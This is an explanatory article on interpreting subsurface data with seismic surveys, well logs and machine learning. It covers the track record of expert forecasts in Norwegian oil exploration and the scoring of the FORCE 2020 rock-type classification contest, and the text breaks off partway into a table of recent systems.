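# AI interpretation of subsurface data and the risk of overconfident drilling and carbon-storage decisions

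## Subsurface data and the decisions that rest on them

Companies that drill for oil and gas or store carbon dioxide underground cannot see the rock they drill or inject into. They choose sites from indirect measurements: sound reflected from buried layers, instrument readings from earlier boreholes, and a few cylinders of rock brought to the surface. Geologists use the word "interpretation" for inferring what is underground from these measurements, such as where a fault runs. A fault is a fracture along which rock has moved, and it can block fluids or let them escape.

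People used to do all of this work by eye and by calculation, but software that learns from examples now does part of it. Dou, Wu and colleagues (2026) reviewed the literature from 2015 to 2025 in *Artificial Intelligence for Subsurface Imaging Understanding* and found that the share of machine-learning methods grew markedly each year, although only fault mapping has come close to stable use in engineering practice. The risk is that the software's output looks more certain than the measurements allow, and a company or regulator then commits to a well or storage site after considering too few possibilities for what may lie below.

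### From echoes to an image

In a marine seismic survey a ship fires air guns, which send pulses of sound downwards, and tows long cables of hydrophones that record the echoes, as the Norwegian Offshore Directorate's *Exploration* chapter of September 2026 describes. On land, crews use vibrating trucks or small explosive charges. Part of the sound turns back wherever the acoustic impedance of the rock changes. Impedance, Z, is density multiplied by the speed of sound. For a wave that meets a boundary head-on, the echo's amplitude as a fraction of the incoming amplitude is

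r = (Z₂ − Z₁) / (Z₂ + Z₁)

where Z₁ belongs to the rock above the boundary and Z₂ to the rock below. Two rocks of equal impedance give no echo at all, however different they are in other ways.

Each hydrophone yields a trace of amplitude against time. Processing specialists filter out noise, add together traces that share a reflection point, and then move each echo to the place it came from, a step called migration. Migration needs a velocity model, a map of how fast sound travels through each part of the rock. Nobody has an exact one beforehand, so the resulting image already incorporates someone's estimate of the rock. In reverse-time migration, a common method, a computer simulates the recordings that an assumed velocity model would produce, subtracts the real recordings, and projects the difference back into the ground. *SAGE* (2026), a paper on uncertainty in seismic imaging, gives a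 formula for this method in which the assumed velocities appear twice.

Interpreters also use velocity to convert travel time into depth. If sound travels through the rock at an average of 3,000 metres per second, an echo that returns after 2.0 seconds comes from 3,000 metres down, because the sound has to travel down and back. If the true average is 5 per cent higher, the boundary lies 150 metres deeper than the map shows.

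The thinnest layer that seismic data can show as a distinct layer depends on wavelength, which is velocity divided by frequency. SEG Wiki's *Seismic Resolution* gives the usual rule, which puts the limit at a quarter of a wavelength. In a thinner layer, the echoes from the top and bottom overlap. Under ordinary conditions of 30 hertz and 3,000 metres per second, a reservoir less than 25 metres thick may have no distinct reflection at its top and base, according to AAPG Explorer's *When Thin Is In, Enhancement Helps*. For the velocities and frequencies that Del Ben's *Risoluzione Sismica* lists as typical, the quarter-wavelength limit ranges from 10 to about 60 metres. In practice, surveys never quite reach the theoretical minimum, according to a teaching page from the University of British Columbia.

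### Well logs and cores

A well log is a continuous record of rock properties down a drilled hole. Instruments moved along the hole take a reading about every 0.15 metres, whereas seismic waves resolve tens of metres, according to Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) in *Robust Well-Log Reconstruction Across Point Gaps and Whole Wells*. The usual instruments measure natural gamma radiation, electrical resistivity, density, the response to neutrons and the travel time of sound. Gamma radiation tends to be high in shale, and resistivity rises where oil or gas replaces salty water. The neutron response depends mostly on hydrogen, and so on fluid in the pores. Density and travel time together give impedance, which ties the well to the seismic image around it.

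Logs have faults too, and Zhang and colleagues list the common ones: the density sensor loses contact where the hole has washed out, the sonic tool gives wrong readings in gas-bearing or fractured rock, and crews ran only some of the instruments in many older wells. Logs also record radiation or resistance rather than rock type, so someone has to infer whether the rock is sandstone or shale.

A core is a cylinder of rock cut out by a hollow drill bit. Laboratories can measure how much pore space it has and how easily fluid flows through it, and a geologist can describe it by eye. *Automated Borehole Core Analysis with Report-Derived Weak Labels and Supervised Crack Segmentation* (2026) illustrates the routine, though for shallow Australian boreholes rather than oil wells. The cores were 61 millimetres across and were laid out in trays and photographed, and a geologist noted their colour,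 weathering, bedding angle and the spacing of defects.

The three kinds of data differ greatly in scale. *Groningen* (2024), a study of the Dutch gas field of that name, combined logs sampled every 20 centimetres with a seismic grid whose cells were 50 metres by 50 metres across and 8 metres high. Each cell is therefore tall enough to span 40 log readings. A core 61 millimetres wide, drilled through the full height of a cell, would sample about a millionth of its volume.

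### Why one set of echoes fits several kinds of rock

Geophysicists write the link between rock and measurement as

d = F(m) + noise

Here m is a model of the subsurface (for example, the impedance at every point), F is the physics that determines what recordings a given subsurface produces, and d is the recorded data. Calculating d from m is the forward problem, which has one answer that a computer can find. The inverse problem is to infer m from d, and it generally has many answers.

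A thin bed of sandstone inside shale shows why. In this example, the shale has a density of 2.40 grams per cubic centimetre and, to keep the arithmetic simple, sound travels at 3,000 metres per second in both rocks.

- Bed A is 5 metres thick with a density of 1.96. The reflection coefficient r at its top is −0.10.
- Bed B is 10 metres thick with a density of 2.17. Its r is −0.05.

The echoes from the top and base of each bed have equal strength, r, and opposite signs, so they nearly cancel. The remaining signal has an amplitude of 2r·sin(πft), where f is the frequency and t is the time sound takes to cross the bed and return. For a thin bed, this amplitude is roughly proportional to r times thickness, which is the same for A and B. At 30 hertz, the two amplitudes are within about 5 per cent of each other, and they would be equal if Bed B were 10.6 metres thick. Timing does not distinguish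 the beds either, because beds below the resolution limit show the same apparent thickness whatever their real thickness, as the Bureau of Economic Geology in Texas explains.

The difference matters to anyone paying for a well. A sandstone with 30 per cent pore space has about the density of Bed B when water fills the pores and about that of Bed A when gas fills most of them, so the same reflection could come from five metres of gas-filled sandstone or ten metres of water-filled sandstone. Real gas would also slow the sound, which would change these numbers but not remove the ambiguity.

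The standard way to handle this is to give up on a single answer and ask for probabilities. *Geophysics-informed invertible operator network for Bayesian geophysical inversion* (2026) states the rule, which is Bayes' theorem:

p(m | d) ∝ p(d | m) · p₀(m)

The probability of a rock model given the data, called the posterior, is proportional to how well the model explains the data times the prior p₀(m), the probability assigned to the model before any measurements. When two models explain the data equally well, the odds between them are therefore the prior odds. If an interpreter starts out thinking gas is twice as likely as water, and both fit the seismic data equally well, the odds stay at two to one. The same holds when the prior comes from a training set in which gas beds happened to be twice as common as water beds.

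Seismic data also lack low frequencies. Echoes show changes in impedance well but don't reliably capture its slow background trend, so estimating absolute values requires a trend from another source. *Multiscale transform based seismic reflectivity inversion using convolutional neural network* (2025) took the trend from a well log in its field test. The resulting seismic estimate agreed well with the log at that well, but away from the well the trend is an assumption.

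### Noise, missing knowledge and the stated range

Some of the uncertainty comes from noise, such as waves, traffic and imperfect instruments. Repeating a measurement and averaging reduces it. The rest comes from limited knowledge. Averaging a hundred surveys of the same kind would do little to separate Bed A from Bed B, because the survey responds to both in nearly the same way. An afternoon of logging in a well through the bed would tell them apart. Geophysicists call the combinations of rock properties that leave no trace in the data the null space. A machine-learning model adds uncertainty from limited knowledge when its training examples included little rock like the rock it is interpreting. Statisticians call uncertainty from noise aleatoric and uncertainty from limited knowledge epistemic. A method that accounts only for noise will give a range that is too narrow.

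Companies usually state ranges with three numbers. P90 is the low estimate, which the outcome has a 90 per cent chance of exceeding. P50 is the middle estimate, and P10 is the high one, with a 10 per cent chance of being exceeded. The Norwegian Offshore Directorate's *Undiscovered resources* chapter uses the wider pair P95 and P05, and explains that the average normally lies somewhat above P50. A few very large possible outcomes raise the average. If a prospect has a P90 of 10 million barrels, a P50 of 30 million and a P10 of 90 million, and the volumes follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the average is about 43 million. Ranges are overconfident when outcomes fall outside them more often than the stated probabilities imply.

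Drilling narrows the range of estimates for a discovery's size but doesn't eliminate uncertainty. When Aker BP found gas in the North Sea in September 2026, the preliminary estimate after drilling still ranged from 1 to 15 million barrels of oil equivalent, according to the news list on the Norwegian Offshore Directorate's *New dashboard provides insight into exploration activity on the NCS* page.

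### What a machine-learning model does

A machine-learning model is a formula with many adjustable numbers, often millions. In training, an algorithm runs the formula on examples with known answers, called labels, and adjusts the numbers until the outputs come close to the labels. People then use the formula on data without labels.

A classification model assigns each input one category from a fixed list. *GeoDecider* (2026), a system for interpreting well logs, classifies the row of log readings at each depth, usually by lithology (rock type). In seismic images, a model classifies every point, for example as on or off a fault, a task computer scientists call segmentation.

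The model calculates a raw score for each class, then converts the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1, usually by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by the total. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 for sandstone, shale and limestone become 67, 24 and 9 per cent. Doubling all three scores keeps the ranking the same but raises sandstone to 87 per cent. The conversion does not ensure that predictions given 87 per cent are correct 87 times in a hundred. Checking that agreement, which statisticians call calibration, requires comparing predictions with outcomes.

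Labels should be treated as cautiously as scores. The Australian cores had no independent measurement to check the geologist's notes against, so a model trained on those notes can at best reproduce that geologist's interpretations. In Groningen, the scale gap left many log readings with identical seismic inputs, some of which had conflicting labels. The researchers deleted duplicates and, where labels conflicted, removed the class 0 example. This is practical, but it removes evidence that the same seismic input can correspond to different labels, so the model cannot learn that ambiguity from its training set.

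### The decisions and what they cost

An oil or gas company first acquires data, then drills an exploration well, or wildcat, to find out whether a prospect holds oil or gas. If it does, the company drills appraisal wells to learn the size of the discovery before developing the field. Norwegian Petroleum's *Investments and costs* puts exploration spending in Norway in 2025 at NOK 33 billion, including seismic surveys, for 49 completed wells. That averages NOK 0.67 billion a well, or about $67 million at the exchange rate used in January by the trade magazine Offshore (2026). *Norway State of Exploration 2016-2025*, from the consultancy Westwood, reports $10.0 billion for 279 well programmes, a lower average of $36 million each. The two reports' figures cover different periods and probably count different things.

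A carbon-storage project goes through site characterisation, permitting, injection and closure. *Reduced Order Costs for CO2 Saline Storage* (Morgan, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a cost study for the US Department of Energy, gives a duration for each stage. *Cost of CO2 Storage* (Hatta, Consoli and Seyyedi, 2025) estimates the cost per tonne over a site's whole life, with an accuracy of −50 to +100 per cent. The costs of single stages are harder to estimate, but in *Technology Data for Carbon Capture, Transport and Storage* the Danish Energy Agency expects the costs of early projects to follow those of oil and gas, since the drilling and materials are much the same.

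| Decision | Recent cost | Can the company undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| Acquire seismic data | Part of Norway's NOK 33 billion in 2025 | Yes, apart from the money |
| Drill an exploration well | $36–67 million on average off Norway | It can plug the well and leave |
| Appraise a discovery | Similar per well; 9 of the 49 wells in 2025 | It can plug the wells and wait |
| Develop a field | About NOK 11 billion ($1.1 billion) per discovery, with operation and shutdown | Hardly; the money is in steel and wells |
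| Characterise a storage site | A 3D survey and at least one well; two years | Yes, apart from the money |
| Permit and build | Two years; cost included in the figure per tonne | Yes until injection, at a growing loss |
| Inject | $2–15 per tonne onshore, $5–31 offshore, where pressure can escape; covers the site's whole life | It can stop, but the gas stays |
| Close | 10–50 years of monitoring, plus $0.07 per tonne (2008 dollars) for the time after | No |

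The development figure comes from the Norwegian Offshore Directorate's estimate of NOK 2,700 billion for about 240 discoveries made since 2000. In the same analysis, about 730 wildcats led to about 370 discoveries, so half the wells failed, and a third of the discoveries are not worth developing. Exploration still returned about four kroner for each one spent. A company that drills many wells can tolerate wrong predictions as long as its probabilities are about right on average. It can also delay development, and the Norwegian Offshore Directorate's *Summary* reports more than 90 undeveloped discoveries.

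A storage operator can rely less on that kind of averaging. Neither cost study includes a stage for taking carbon dioxide back out, and in the United States EPA rules require the operator to set money aside for plugging wells, site care after injection and emergencies. The permit is therefore the last real checkpoint. NSTA, the British regulator, normally expects appraisal drilling and new seismic data before it grants a permit, and the licence lapses if the operator does not obtain one.

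How a site's geology is interpreted affects its estimated storage cost. Hatta and colleagues find that storage can cost up to four times as much where sealing faults or rock layering close a formation off, because pressure builds up and limits injection. In their worst offshore case, the cost reaches $147 per tonne. Early data tend to miss faults. The Danish Energy Agency reports that, in its experience, the geology looks more complex as data accumulate, and seemingly simple structures often turn out to be faulted. A first map showing one wide, unbroken formation may well lead to an underestimate of the site's cost.

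## How well experts have predicted the subsurface

To check how well human experts interpret the subsurface, some researchers have given many people the same seismic image and compared their answers. Others have compared companies' forecasts with what the wells later found or produced. The experts' record is far from perfect, and a fair test of a machine-learning model compares its performance with that record.

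### One image, many interpretations

Real seismic images don't come with a correct interpretation to check against, so Bond, Gibbs and colleagues (2007), in *What do you think this is?*, made a synthetic image from a model they had built. They used software to stretch a stack of flat layers so that a fault slipped one way, then squeeze them so that the same fault slipped back, a sequence geologists call inversion. In 2005 and 2006 they gave the image, printed on A4 paper, to 412 geoscientists at conferences, workshops and universities in Europe, North America and the Middle East. Each person made one interpretation, with almost no background information.

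Only 21 per cent of participants recognised inversion anywhere in the image, and 10 per cent placed it on a single structure, as in the model. The most common answer, at 26 per cent, was thrusting, which involves only squeezing. Just 23 per cent marked all three main fault strands. The 21 per cent figure slightly understates how well participants did, because the team could not tell what setting 32 per cent of the answers implied and counted them as wrong. About 31 per cent of the answers they could classify were right.

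Students and people with more than 15 years in the field had the same failure rate, 76 per cent. But Bond told AAPG Explorer that geoscientists with more experience were more willing to identify and label features, whether or not they were right.

Bond and colleagues attribute the results mainly to prior knowledge. People apply the concept freshest in their minds, keep to the accepted interpretation of a region, and look for features that confirm what they already believe. Two participants with over 15 years' experience marked the same features near the top of the image as faults, although the model had no faults there. The specialist in thrusting called them thrust faults, and the specialist in stretching called them extensional faults. Across the whole group, though, specialism had little effect. Thrust specialists chose thrusting 29 per cent of the time and everyone else 27 per cent.

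The number of techniques people used was a better guide to who got it right. Of the 176 participants who used one technique, such as tracing layers or marking faults, 13 per cent recognised inversion, compared with 25 per cent of the 202 who used two and 52 per cent of the 31 who used three. Only two people used four, and both were right. The study treats the number of techniques as a sign of how hard someone questioned the data. That seems plausible, but the techniques weren't assigned at random, and better interpreters may simply have used more of them.

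The exercise was also harder than the real job. Interpreters normally know where in the world they are, have wells to check against, and can test a first idea by collecting more data. According to the paper, several geologically sound answers fit the image, so part of the low score reflects that ambiguity rather than poor skill. The participants' handling of a patch with almost no signal is less excusable. Sixty-two per cent marked something there, and many labelled it as gas or rising salt or mud, when the model had a small fault in that spot.

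Better data reduce the spread of interpretations but don't eliminate it. Schaaf and Bond (2019), in *Quantification of uncertainty in 3-D seismic interpretation*, collected the work of 78 final-year students who had interpreted a 3D survey of the Gullfaks field in the North Sea, with data from 14 wells. Although the area has a fairly simple structure of tilted blocks, the students connected its three main faults in 11 different ways, and the most common arrangement differed from the published expert interpretation. How the faults connect determines how many separate compartments a reservoir has, and so how fluids move through it.

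The students also disagreed about where the faults were. The standard deviation of a fault's position averaged between 384 and 791 metres, depending on the fault, and it grew with depth. Wells reduced disagreement about one rock layer in the west of the survey, where reflections were strong, but not in the noisy east. This was the students' first practical course in 3D interpretation, and Schaaf and Bond expect professionals to differ less. Gullfaks has no known correct interpretation, so the study can measure disagreement but not error.

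### Two ways for a range to be wrong

Forecasts are optimistic if, on average, they are more favourable than the outcomes, and overconfident if their ranges are too narrow.

Suppose a company gives the same 80 per cent range, 80 to 120 million barrels, for a hundred fields. If the outcomes are spread evenly between 50 and 150 million, they average 100 million, so the company is not optimistic. But it is badly overconfident, because only 40 outcomes fall inside the range instead of the expected 80. If the outcomes instead vary as much as the company expected but average 80 million, the range is the right width but too high, so the forecasts are optimistic. Many outcomes will still fall outside the range, nearly all of them below it. Counting the misses therefore cannot distinguish overconfidence from optimism, but knowing which side they fall on helps.

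### What Norwegian exploration wells found

Experts have clearly done better than chance at finding oil and gas off Norway. In *Randomness, Serendipity and Luck in Petroleum Exploration*, Milkov and Navidi (2019) estimate that wells drilled at random there would succeed 1.3 per cent of the time, whereas the industry's success rate rose from about 20 per cent to between 40 and 50 per cent over 50 years. It is harder to show that one company is better than another. Milkov and Navidi simulated 10,000 drilling histories in which only luck separated the eight largest companies, and the real differences in success rates up to 2005 were well within the simulated range. In a larger worldwide sample, luck accounted for 39 per cent of the variation between companies in geological success, so skill may explain some of the rest.

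Forecasts of how much a successful well will find have been less accurate. The Norwegian Offshore Directorate's *Exploration look-back analyses* compares the sizes companies estimated before drilling with the sizes of the discoveries.

| Period | Forecasts compared with discoveries | Average overestimate of size | Finds inside the stated range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8th to 14th licensing rounds | Estimates in licence applications | 2.2 times | 2 in 10 |
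| 1990–97 | Estimates for 195 wildcats | 2.5 times | – |
| 1998–2007 | Operators' reports on wildcats | 2.5 times | – |
| 2007–16, oil | Operators' reports on drilling targets | 1.4 times | 58% |
| 2007–16, gas | Operators' reports on drilling targets | 2.1 times | 47% |

Companies applying for a licence may have reasons to overstate a prospect's potential, so the regulator used estimates made for drilling instead in its study of 1990–97. The overestimate did not shrink, either in that study or in 1998–2007, when most prospects were based on 3D seismic data.

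The factor of 1.4 for oil is not clear evidence of progress, because the last study used a different method. Earlier studies counted wells, but this one counted drilling targets, and one well can have several. It also left out discoveries that the operator had not forecast or had reported in too little detail. The regulator itself warns against comparing the results directly.

Its figures allow a rough separation of the two errors. The stated range runs from P90 to P10, so 10 per cent of finds should fall on each side. For gas, 37 per cent fell below and 16 per cent above. Both shares are too large, which means the ranges were too narrow, and the larger share below means they were also too high. For oil, 36 per cent fell below and 6 per cent above, which looks more like optimism. If outcomes follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, these shares imply that the ranges were about three-quarters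 as wide as they should have been for oil, and about half as wide for gas.

Some of the overestimate would appear even if forecasters were right on average across all the prospects they assessed. Companies drill the prospects that look best, and a prospect can look best because someone overestimated it. The look-backs cannot measure the size of this effect because companies don't drill the prospects they reject.

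Companies also understated the chance that a well would find anything, which partly offset their overestimates of size. In an invented example, a company gives a prospect a 30 per cent chance of holding 50 million barrels, but prospects of that kind succeed 45 per cent of the time and hold 25 million when they do. The company expects an average of 15 million barrels per well and gets about 11 million. The Directorate reports that actual exploration portfolios still deliver less than companies expect. Leaving small discoveries out of the forecast would produce both errors, because it would raise the predicted average size and lower the predicted chance of a find.

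Companies also misjudged why wells would fail. The Norwegian Offshore Directorate's *Fact box 3.4 Analysing dry exploration wells* covers more than 300 targets drilled in 2007–19. In the Norwegian Sea, companies named the source (whether oil or gas had formed and reached the target) as the main risk for 22 per cent of targets, but the source was at fault in more than 40 per cent. Traps, the shapes and seals that hold oil and gas in place, worked more often than companies predicted.

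Discoveries that exceeded forecasts are easy to undercount, since the study of 2007–16 excluded surprise finds. The Norwegian Offshore Directorate acknowledges in *Fact box – Surprises* that forecast ranges for well-explored areas can seldom or never include a discovery as large as Johan Sverdrup, one of Norway's biggest fields. The dashboard it launched in 2025 tracks wells and discovery rates, which don't measure forecast quality. But its *Prognosis and result* table lists both forecasts and results for wildcat wells, so outsiders can do part of the checking themselves.

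### Forecasts at the point of investment

By the time a company decides to develop a field, it has drilled into the reservoir and knows far more than it did before exploration. Bratvold, Mohus and colleagues (2020), in *Production Forecasting*, obtained the confidential forecasts that operators had filed for Norwegian oil fields approved between 1995 and 2017. For 32 fields, they compared the forecast 80 per cent range with actual production over the first four years. They aligned the forecast and actual start dates so that construction delays would not count as forecast errors.

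Production fell within the forecast range in 10 of the 32 fields, when about 26 would be expected if the forecasts were well calibrated. It fell below the median forecast in 27 fields, compared with an expected 16, and below the low estimate (P90) in 19, compared with an expected 3 or so.

Forecasts were no better at the end of the period than at the start. For fields approved in 1996, the smoothed average shortfall in production was about half of the forecast. It had vanished by 2008 but was back to about half by 2017, although the last few approvals had only one to three years of production data. Meanwhile, the number of papers on probabilistic production forecasting grew by more than 600 per cent. More elaborate uncertainty modelling did not, by itself, make the stated uncertainty more accurate, and the same could be true of machine learning.

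Bratvold and colleagues reject bad luck as the explanation because luck would produce errors in both directions. They attribute the errors to two causes, honest error and strategic misstatement. Forecasters make honest errors when they concentrate on the details of their own project and neglect how similar projects turned out. Strategic misstatement means inflating production forecasts to get a project approved. The forecasts alone cannot show which cause applied to a given field. Bratvold and colleagues suspect misstatement because forecasts tended to be more optimistic after low oil prices, when projects are harder to justify. That evidence is thin because they compared a smoothed curve with oil prices at several time lags and picked the lag that fit best.

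A larger follow-up study weakens the suspicion further. *Field Features Do Not Explain Greenfield Production Forecasting Bias* (Nesvold and Bratvold, 2022) assembled forecasts for 71 Norwegian fields and tested 16 features as predictors of bias, including field size, reservoir complexity and the oil price two years before approval. None of the study's machine-learning models could predict which forecasts would be poor. This gives no support to the idea that the oil price drives misstatement, though it does not rule out misstatement itself.

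The follow-up also found somewhat milder errors, with a little over 40 per cent of fields below the low estimate after four years. Part of the difference probably comes from how the ranges were calculated. Bratvold and colleagues built each four-year range from separate yearly ranges by adding the variances, which assumes that a bad first year does not make a bad second year more likely. If the yearly ranges are equally wide and production in all four years rises and falls together, the true range is twice as wide as the calculated one. Nesvold and Bratvold avoided this problem by using the operators' own cumulative forecasts. The 2020 sample had other limits. It covered only oil in one country and dropped fields without usable ranges, and early guidelines did not define what probability a "low" or "high" estimate stood for.

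In the larger study, Nesvold and Bratvold shifted all the forecasts down by the average shortfall, which removed the optimism without changing the widths of the ranges. The share of fields inside the range barely changed, because fewer outcomes fell below it but about as many more fell above. Norwegian operators were therefore overconfident as well as optimistic, and correcting only the optimism would have left their ranges too narrow.

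Geology does not explain all of this, since late drilling and faulty equipment also cut production. Still, a very simple forecast beat the operators' own in the study. It was the average production curve of 19 abandoned fields, scaled to each new field's expected volume and lifetime, with fixed multipliers for the low and high estimates. The multipliers were based on past data, so hindsight may have helped slightly. Any model that forecasts production ought to beat this curve as well as the operators' forecasts.

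### The labels that models learn from

Experts with this track record also label most of the data used to train AI models. *70 years of machine learning in geoscience in review* (2020) notes that the "ground truth" for seismic images usually comes from experts, whose uncertainty enters the labels as noise. *Effective Data Selection for Seismic Interpretation through Disagreement* (2024) adds that labels can differ substantially depending on what information the interpreter had. Dou and colleagues conclude that an objective ground truth for field data is unattainable. They consider it an advantage that a trained model always gives the same output for the same input, but this also means the model consistently repeats mistakes it learned from the labels.

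Pooling several interpreters' answers reduces error when their mistakes are unrelated and cancel out. In the 2007 experiment, the mistakes did not cancel out. A vote among the 412 participants would have chosen thrusting, so a model trained on the majority label would have learned a wrong answer that appeared well supported.

In *CRACKS* (Prabhushankar, Kokilepersaud and colleagues, 2024), 26 novices, eight graduate students and one geophysicist marked faults on the same 400 slices of a Dutch North Sea survey and said whether they were certain of each fault. The participants with more expertise were certain less often. The novices, who had watched a five-minute video, were certain of 48 per cent of their faults, the students of 24 per cent, and the geophysicist of 11 per cent (850 out of 7,636). The last figure comes from only one expert, who worked from the images alone, without well logs.

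For their main experiments, Prabhushankar and colleagues trained a fault detector on 815 of the geophysicist's faults, 118 certain and 697 uncertain. They labeled them all simply as faults, so the training labels did not include the geophysicist's doubt.

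## Reading rock type and rock properties from well logs

A well 3,000 metres deep, logged every 0.15 metres, has about 20,000 readings from each instrument. Companies use machine learning to assign a rock type to each depth, to estimate porosity (the share of the rock that is pore space), and to fill in missing logs. Geologists then use the results to calibrate the seismic image around the well, so a mistake in one well can also affect how they interpret the surrounding rock.

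Much of the public evidence comes from one set of Norwegian wells. FORCE, a forum in which oil companies and Norwegian authorities cooperate on research, released data from 118 wells for a contest in 2020, and researchers still test new models on that data.

### From raw curves to a reservoir model

Log interpretation starts with cleaning the data. Zhang and colleagues, who used the FORCE wells to study missing logs, deleted physically impossible values and density spikes one or two readings long, but kept thicker anomalies such as coal beds. Where the hole was more than 2 inches wider than the drill bit, they left the density readings out of both training and scoring. Excluding such unreliable readings is sensible, but it means the published errors describe sections in good condition. Companies often need a rebuilt log because the hole is damaged, and in those sections there is no trustworthy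 reading to check the model against.

Logs from different wells also need a common scale. For a contest entry described in *The Pitfalls and Insights of Log Facies Classification*, Guarido, Emery and colleagues (2020) subtracted each log's median within the well and divided the result by the log's standard deviation. This removes differences between instruments, but it also removes some real differences between wells. If one well is mostly shale and another mostly sandstone, the median gamma reading becomes zero in both.

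Few wells have every log, and the three best teams in the contest handled the gaps differently. FORCE reports that the winner left them empty, the runner-up estimated missing values from physically related logs, and the third team filled them with the median. All three scored within about two percentage points of each other, so the choice seems to have mattered little for identifying rock types.

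FORCE hired geoscientists to label each depth with one of 12 rock types and grade their confidence as high, medium or low. The classes overlap, since the list includes sandstone, shale and "sandstone/shale". The geoscientists also worked partly from the same logs that the models receive, so a high score partly reflects how closely a model matches their reading of those logs.

A model's raw predictions often switch rock type every few readings, which is more often than real layers change. The third-placed team ran a median filter down the well to replace isolated predictions. A median filter with a five-reading window removes any bed one or two readings thick (up to 0.3 metres), even if the bed is real.

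A gentler method is to check how plausible each switch is. Cheng, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *GeoMind*, count how often one rock type follows another in the training wells and estimate the probability of a switch from a to b as

P(a→b) = (N_ab + λ) / (N_a + λC)

where N_ab is the number of times b directly follows a, N_a is the number of times anything follows a, C is the number of rock types, and λ is a small constant that keeps unseen switches from having zero probability. Suppose there are five rock types, λ is 1, and the training wells have 995 shale readings, none followed directly by limestone. The estimated probability of that switch is 1 in 1,000, and the program flags it for review. A real but unusual boundary gets the same flag.

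Finally, the results go into a reservoir model, usually as rock type and porosity. For sandstone, the common formula for porosity is

φ = (2.65 − ρ) / (2.65 − 1.00)

where ρ is the logged density in grams per cubic centimetre, 2.65 is the density of the solid grains and 1.00 that of the fluid. An error of 0.05 in density changes the porosity by three percentage points. A wrong rock type can do far more damage. Rock salt, or halite, has almost no pore space but reads about 2.03 on a density log. If a model labels it sandstone, the formula gives a porosity of 38 per cent, so a layer that seals fluids in would enter the reservoir model as an excellent place to find them. A person looking at the other logs would very likely notice, but an automatic chain might not.

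### The FORCE 2020 contest

The contest drew 329 teams, of which 148 submitted predictions. Teams trained their models on 98 labelled wells. A public leaderboard scored their predictions on 10 more wells, for which they had the logs but not the labels. FORCE then invited the top 30 teams to submit finished models and ran these on 10 blind wells, whose data no contestant had received.

The organisers scored predictions with a penalty matrix, a table that gives a penalty for every combination of true and predicted rock type. The penalty for a correct answer is zero. RSI-Bench's *Subsurface Interpretation*, a coding task built on the contest data, lists the other penalties as ranging from 1.375 for confusing limestone with chalk to 4.0 for confusing sandstone with halite. The score is the negative of the average penalty, so a perfect score is zero.

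For example, two models classify the same ten readings. Model A makes two mistakes, both between limestone and chalk, and scores −(2 × 1.375)/10 = −0.275. Model B makes one mistake, between sandstone and halite, and scores −4.0/10 = −0.40, so it ranks lower despite being right more often. Similarly, the third-placed model in the final table had more correct answers than the second.

The matrix penalises some mistakes more than others, but it doesn't account for how rare each rock is. About 62 per cent of the labelled readings were shale. Guarido and colleagues tested several models on 20 wells not used in training. The model with the best average accuracy across rock types, 56 per cent, scored −1.35, worse than the −0.96 scored by a model that called every reading shale. Their best score, −0.58, came from a combination of models that found only 41 per cent of each type on average and almost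 always labelled halite and anhydrite (another mineral that forms tight, sealing layers) as sandstone. That error carries one of the heaviest penalties in the matrix, but it hardly affected the total because the wells contained little salt.

Olawale Ibrahim, an undergraduate in Nigeria, won with a model that got 80 per cent of the blind readings right. The next few models reached 78 to 79 per cent. Several positions had changed since the public leaderboard. A team from Milan was second there (Picetti, 2020, *2nd place at Xeek FORCE Challenge on Machine Predicted Lithology*) but fifth on the blind wells (ISPL, *Fifth Place in the FORCE Machine Learning competition*).

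FORCE attributes the difference in scores partly to models that fitted the earlier data too closely. Ibrahim had tried to prevent this by repeatedly setting aside training wells for his own tests, and his score was one of the few that rose on the blind wells. The blind wells also contained more halite and anhydrite and less sandstone, so a model that ignored salt could do well on the leaderboard and then score poorly on them. With only ten blind wells, luck also played a part. FORCE wrote afterwards that it should have held back more wells, and it regards the top seven teams as joint winners.

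The average also hides large differences between wells. In well 16/7-6, more than 60 per cent of the predictions disagreed with the labels. Some were harmless, such as confusing limestone with chalk, and many others involved mixtures of sand, silt and shale that experts also find hard to classify.

Peter Bormann, one of the organisers, suggests that 80 per cent may be close to the limit, given the labels, the logs and the loosely defined rock types. In well 16/2-7, in the Johan Sverdrup field, the official label showed limestone in the middle of sandstone, and none of the models predicted it. The interpreters who labelled it had followed a wrong symbol on an old drilling record. A core from that depth was conglomerate and breccia, rocks made of cemented pebbles and fragments. Bormann concludes on FORCE's results page that the models give "an extremely valid second opinion", and recommends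 looking closely wherever they disagree with the existing interpretation.

This seems a good use for them, but the 80 per cent limit is still a guess. FORCE reports no second, independent labelling of the blind wells, which would have shown how often two interpreters agree. Doubtful labels also do not readily explain why all the top models did badly on coal, dolomite and tuff (hardened volcanic ash). In the Johan Sverdrup well, the core resolved the question. The models had all learned from the same labels, so their agreement was weaker evidence than it seemed.

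### Trees, sequence networks and foundation models

The two best entries in the FORCE contest used boosted trees. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions about the readings, such as whether the gamma radiation is above a certain value. Boosting adds small trees one after another, each fitted to the remaining errors of the earlier ones. The method is quick to train, can handle patchy data and has a good record on this task. The four leading teams in the *Geophysical Tutorial Machine Learning Contest 2016* all used it. Its main weakness is that it treats each depth separately, so the best FORCE teams added context by hand, such as how fast each log changes with depth.

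Sequence networks take in a whole stretch of log at once, so they can pick up patterns that span several readings and use the measured values on either side of a gap. Zhang and colleagues compared boosted trees with a standard sequence network at filling gaps in density logs. On the 10 blind wells from the contest, the trees had a typical error of 0.114 g/cm³ and the network 0.055. This comparison favoured the network, because the trees received only the other logs at the same depth, not the density measured above and below the gap. When the researchers removed the entire density log from wells in New Zealand, where neither model had been trained, the trees did slightly better, with an error of 0.128 against 0.132.

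Foundation models first learn from large numbers of unlabelled logs, which are much easier to obtain than labelled ones, and then need only a few labelled wells for a particular task. There is still little evidence that they outperform boosted trees. Cheng and colleagues compared boosted trees with MOMENT, a general-purpose foundation model for time series. MOMENT did slightly worse on a small set of FORCE wells and slightly better on a larger North Sea collection.

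### Recent systems and their scores

Four systems from 2025 and 2026 illustrate the current state of the field. WLFM is a foundation model for well logs. GeoMind is an agent, meaning a language model that calls other programs as tools. ST-KF, from Zhang and colleagues, rebuilds missing logs, and GeoLog-Agent does the same with help from a language model.

| System | Wells | How the wells were split | Score on test wells | Uncertainty |
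|---|---|---|---|---|
| WLFM | 1,200 for pretraining | By well | 74% of rock types right; 78% after fine-tuning | None |
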